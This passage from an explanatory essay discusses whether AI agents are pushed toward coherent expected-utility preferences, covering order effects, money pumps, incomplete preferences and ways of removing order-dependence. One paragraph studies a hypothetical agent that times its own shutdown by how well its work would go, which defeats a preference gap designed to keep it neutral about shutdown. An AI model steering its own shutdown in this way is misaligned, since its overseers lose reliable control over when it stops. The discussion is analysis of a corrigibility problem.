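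The same reasoning, applied to the parcel agent's two rankings, shows that an order effect can be costly even if each choice looks harmless. Suppose the figures above hold on dry days, so the fast road is worth 3 dollars more than the slow road after the agent thinks about speed and 1 dollar less after it thinks about safety. On icy days, the fast road is worth 1 dollar more after it thinks about speed and 3 dollars less after it thinks about safety. Each order of questions is equally likely. The table shows what four policies are worth over one dry day and one icy day, compared with always taking the slow road.

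| Policy | Value by the speed-first ranking | Value by the safety-first ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Let the order of questions decide | 2 | −2 |
| Fast when dry, slow when icy | 3 | −1 |
| Always fast | 4 | −4 |
| Always slow | 0 | 0 |

Taking the fast road only when it is dry is a dollar better, by both rankings, than letting the order of the questions decide. An agent that lets the order decide each day is therefore following a dominated policy, although nobody is exploiting it. The loss arises because the stakes vary from day to day. If every day were dry, no other policy would be better than letting the order decide by both rankings.

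Thornley replies that an agent can make this kind of gain without completing its preferences if it compares whole series of choices in advance. The parcel agent could plan the whole winter at once, choose the dry-day policy, and still have no settled view of how much speed is worth.

Wentworth objects that real agents don't know in advance which trades they will be offered. Thornley answers that agents can assign probabilities to the possible trades, and that an agent unaware of a missed opportunity has no reason to change its preferences because of it. If he is right, the pressure to change must come from a designer or training process that accounts for the whole series of trades, a possibility Wentworth and Lorell mention.

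Another critic of Thornley claimed that a trader could charge an agent for the chance to complete its preferences, but withdrew the argument after realizing that it relied on a loss that Thornley's rule avoids. The critic also gave an example in which an agent has no preference between working and shutting down, and chooses each with equal probability. Before choosing, it learns whether its work would go well, which it would 90% of the time. The agent therefore does good work 45% of the time, does bad work 5% of the time, and shuts down the other 50%. If it instead commits to shutting down whenever the work would go badly, and in four ninths of the cases where it would go well, it still shuts down 50% of the time but does good work the other 50%.

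An agent that avoids dominated plans has a reason to make this commitment. Its overall chance of shutting down stays the same, but it now chooses when to shut down according to how its work is going. The gap in its preferences was meant to stop it from trying to influence its shutdown, so avoiding dominated plans can undermine the reason for keeping the gap.

### Other possible end points

These pressures might not all lead towards expected utility maximization. In *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, Anna Salamon suggests that an expected utility maximizer may be only one of several stable forms a mind can take. People and language models that treat such a maximizer as a role model may become more like it, while those with a different role model may develop differently.

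Salamon tentatively offers an economy as an example of an alternative. An economy has no fixed utility function, because influence shifts between people with different goals as they gain and lose money. It can also violate independence. Someone who worries about a flood spends money preparing for it, and so has less influence if the flood never comes. Adding a chance of a flood therefore changes what the economy favours when there is no flood. Yet economies become better at achieving things over time.

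Wentworth and Lorell take the opposite view of markets, arguing that traders have an incentive to sign contracts that would make the market as a whole act like a single maximizer. If real markets don't act like one, as most economists think, someone could make money by arranging those contracts. Salamon admits to knowing of no mathematical account of how an economy could protect itself from thieves and invaders, but also knows of none that explains how a maximizer could keep parts of itself from acquiring new goals. The existence of stable forms other than a maximizer is a conjecture, but the coherence argument needs some reason to rule them out.

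### Three ways to become consistent

If the pressure is strong enough that the agent or its developers decide to remove its order-dependence, the result depends on how they do it. For example, an agent might be choosing between three roads, A, B and C, and the utilities it assigns them might depend on what it thinks about first.

| First thought | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10 | 8 | 5 | A, B, C |
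| Safety | 1 | 9 | 8 | B, C, A |
| Cost | 6 | 2 | 7 | C, A, B |
| Average | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 | C, B, A |

The simplest remedy is to use the same order every time. An agent that always thinks about speed first will choose A, and one that always thinks about safety first will choose B. Each has a single ranking that satisfies the axioms. Fixing the order of a list of options is less reliable, since an agent that favors the last item can still have cyclic preferences if it always sorts the list alphabetically. Frohmann and colleagues also object that a fixed order only selects one of the order-dependent results. In their tests, the order in which an initial search returned the documents was not consistently the best.

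Averaging the utilities over the three orders makes the agent choose C. It also produces a consistent ranking of lotteries. If the agent's utilities in order o are uₒ, then averaging a lottery's expected utility over n orders gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{o}\sum_{\omega} L(\omega)\,u_o(\omega) \;=\; \sum_{\omega} L(\omega)\,\bar u(\omega), \quad \text{where} \quad \bar u(\omega) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{o} u_o(\omega).$$

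The right-hand side is an ordinary expected utility, so an agent that ranks lotteries by it satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

However, averaging requires a common scale, which the agent's choices don't provide. Tripling every number in the speed row would not change any choice the agent makes after thinking about speed first. But it would change the averages to 12.3 for A, 11.7 for B and 10 for C, so A would win.

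Averaging can even lead the agent to choose an option it would not have chosen in either order. Suppose a fast, a medium-speed and a slow road have utilities of 3, 2.2 and 1 when the agent thinks about speed first, and 1, 2.2 and 3 when it thinks about safety first. It chooses the fast road in the first case and the slow road in the second. The fast and slow roads each have an average utility of 2, while the medium-speed road has 2.2, so an agent that averages takes the medium-speed road.

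Averaging over every order of a long list is impractical, since even ten options have 3,628,800 orders. Liu and colleagues describe two shortcuts: sampling orders at random, or rotating the list so that each option appears once in each position. Averaging over orders also does not remove other inconsistencies. Frohmann and colleagues found that a document's score depended on which other documents were in the prompt, even when the order stayed the same.

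Using a majority vote instead can leave the agent worse off. Two of the three rankings in the table put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. An agent that follows the majority on each pair therefore has cyclic preferences, although none of the original rankings is cyclic. A trader could then use an ordinary money pump without controlling what the agent thinks about first. Voting only on the best option wouldn't help here, because A, B and C would get one vote each.

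A position effect alone can produce this cycle. If an agent always ranks items in the order it sees them, rotating the list gives the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. A majority vote over these rankings then creates a cycle among items that the agent has no other reason to rank.

The same cycle can arise when a company's board decides by majority vote, even if every member has consistent preferences. Critics of the second premise observe that companies with such boards survive in competitive markets. Either the cycles do little harm, or voting has benefits that make up for them.

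Developers can also design a model so that order cannot affect it. Liu and colleagues recommend tree attention, in which the model reads each option as if it came straight after the question, without seeing the other options. When they applied this to a model they had already trained, it removed all order effects and lowered accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. But the model's new answers may not match the answers it originally gave for any particular order, or the average of those answers across orders. Frohmann and colleagues add that a design like this loses some of the information the model could have gained by reading the options together.

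### What the agent becomes consistent about

The training method of Frohmann and colleagues separates the pressure to be consistent from the choice of what to be consistent about. It makes the following sum as small as possible:

$$\operatorname{mean}_d\big(s_1(d) - y(d)\big)^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\operatorname{mean}_d\big(s_i(d) - \bar s(d)\big)^2.$$

Here sᵢ(d) is the model's score for document d in the i-th order, s̄(d) is the average of its scores over N orders, y(d) is a target score from a teacher model, and λ controls the strength of the penalty for inconsistency. If the model scores a document 0.9 in one order and 0.5 in another, the penalty before multiplying by λ is 0.04. It would fall to zero if the two scores became equal, whether at 0.9, 0.7 or 0.1. Only the target makes one of these results better than the others. Frohmann and colleagues report that without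 the target, the model becomes consistent but its scores become unrelated to relevance.

A money pump gives the parcel agent a reason to stop paying for round trips, but it doesn't determine which preferences the agent should adopt, because any stable price gap between the roads would stop the payments. The gains from settling preferences in advance narrow the choice a little. They rule out letting the order decide on both dry and icy days, but still allow always taking the fast road, always taking the slow road, or switching with the weather. An agent that gives the speed-first ranking a weight of w and the safety-first ranking a weight of 1 − w will always take the slow road if w is below 1/4, always take the fast road if w is above 3/4, and switch with the weather in between.

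Grace expects reform to change an agent's preferences only slightly. If an agent is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls, it is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to start wanting red squares. On dry days, the parcel agent's corresponding range runs from valuing the fast road at 1 dollar less than the slow one to valuing it at 3 dollars more. This range includes zero, so even if Grace is right, the agent could end up preferring either road.

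Grace also expects a reformed agent to pursue its goals more forcefully, because less of its effort cancels out. A company that keeps switching between three chief executives with different priorities wastes work on projects that the next one abandons. It would get more done under any one of them, but what it did would depend on which one stayed. Levine thinks it would be an important advance to have a theory that could predict an AI agent's effective utility function from its training, which researchers don't yet have.
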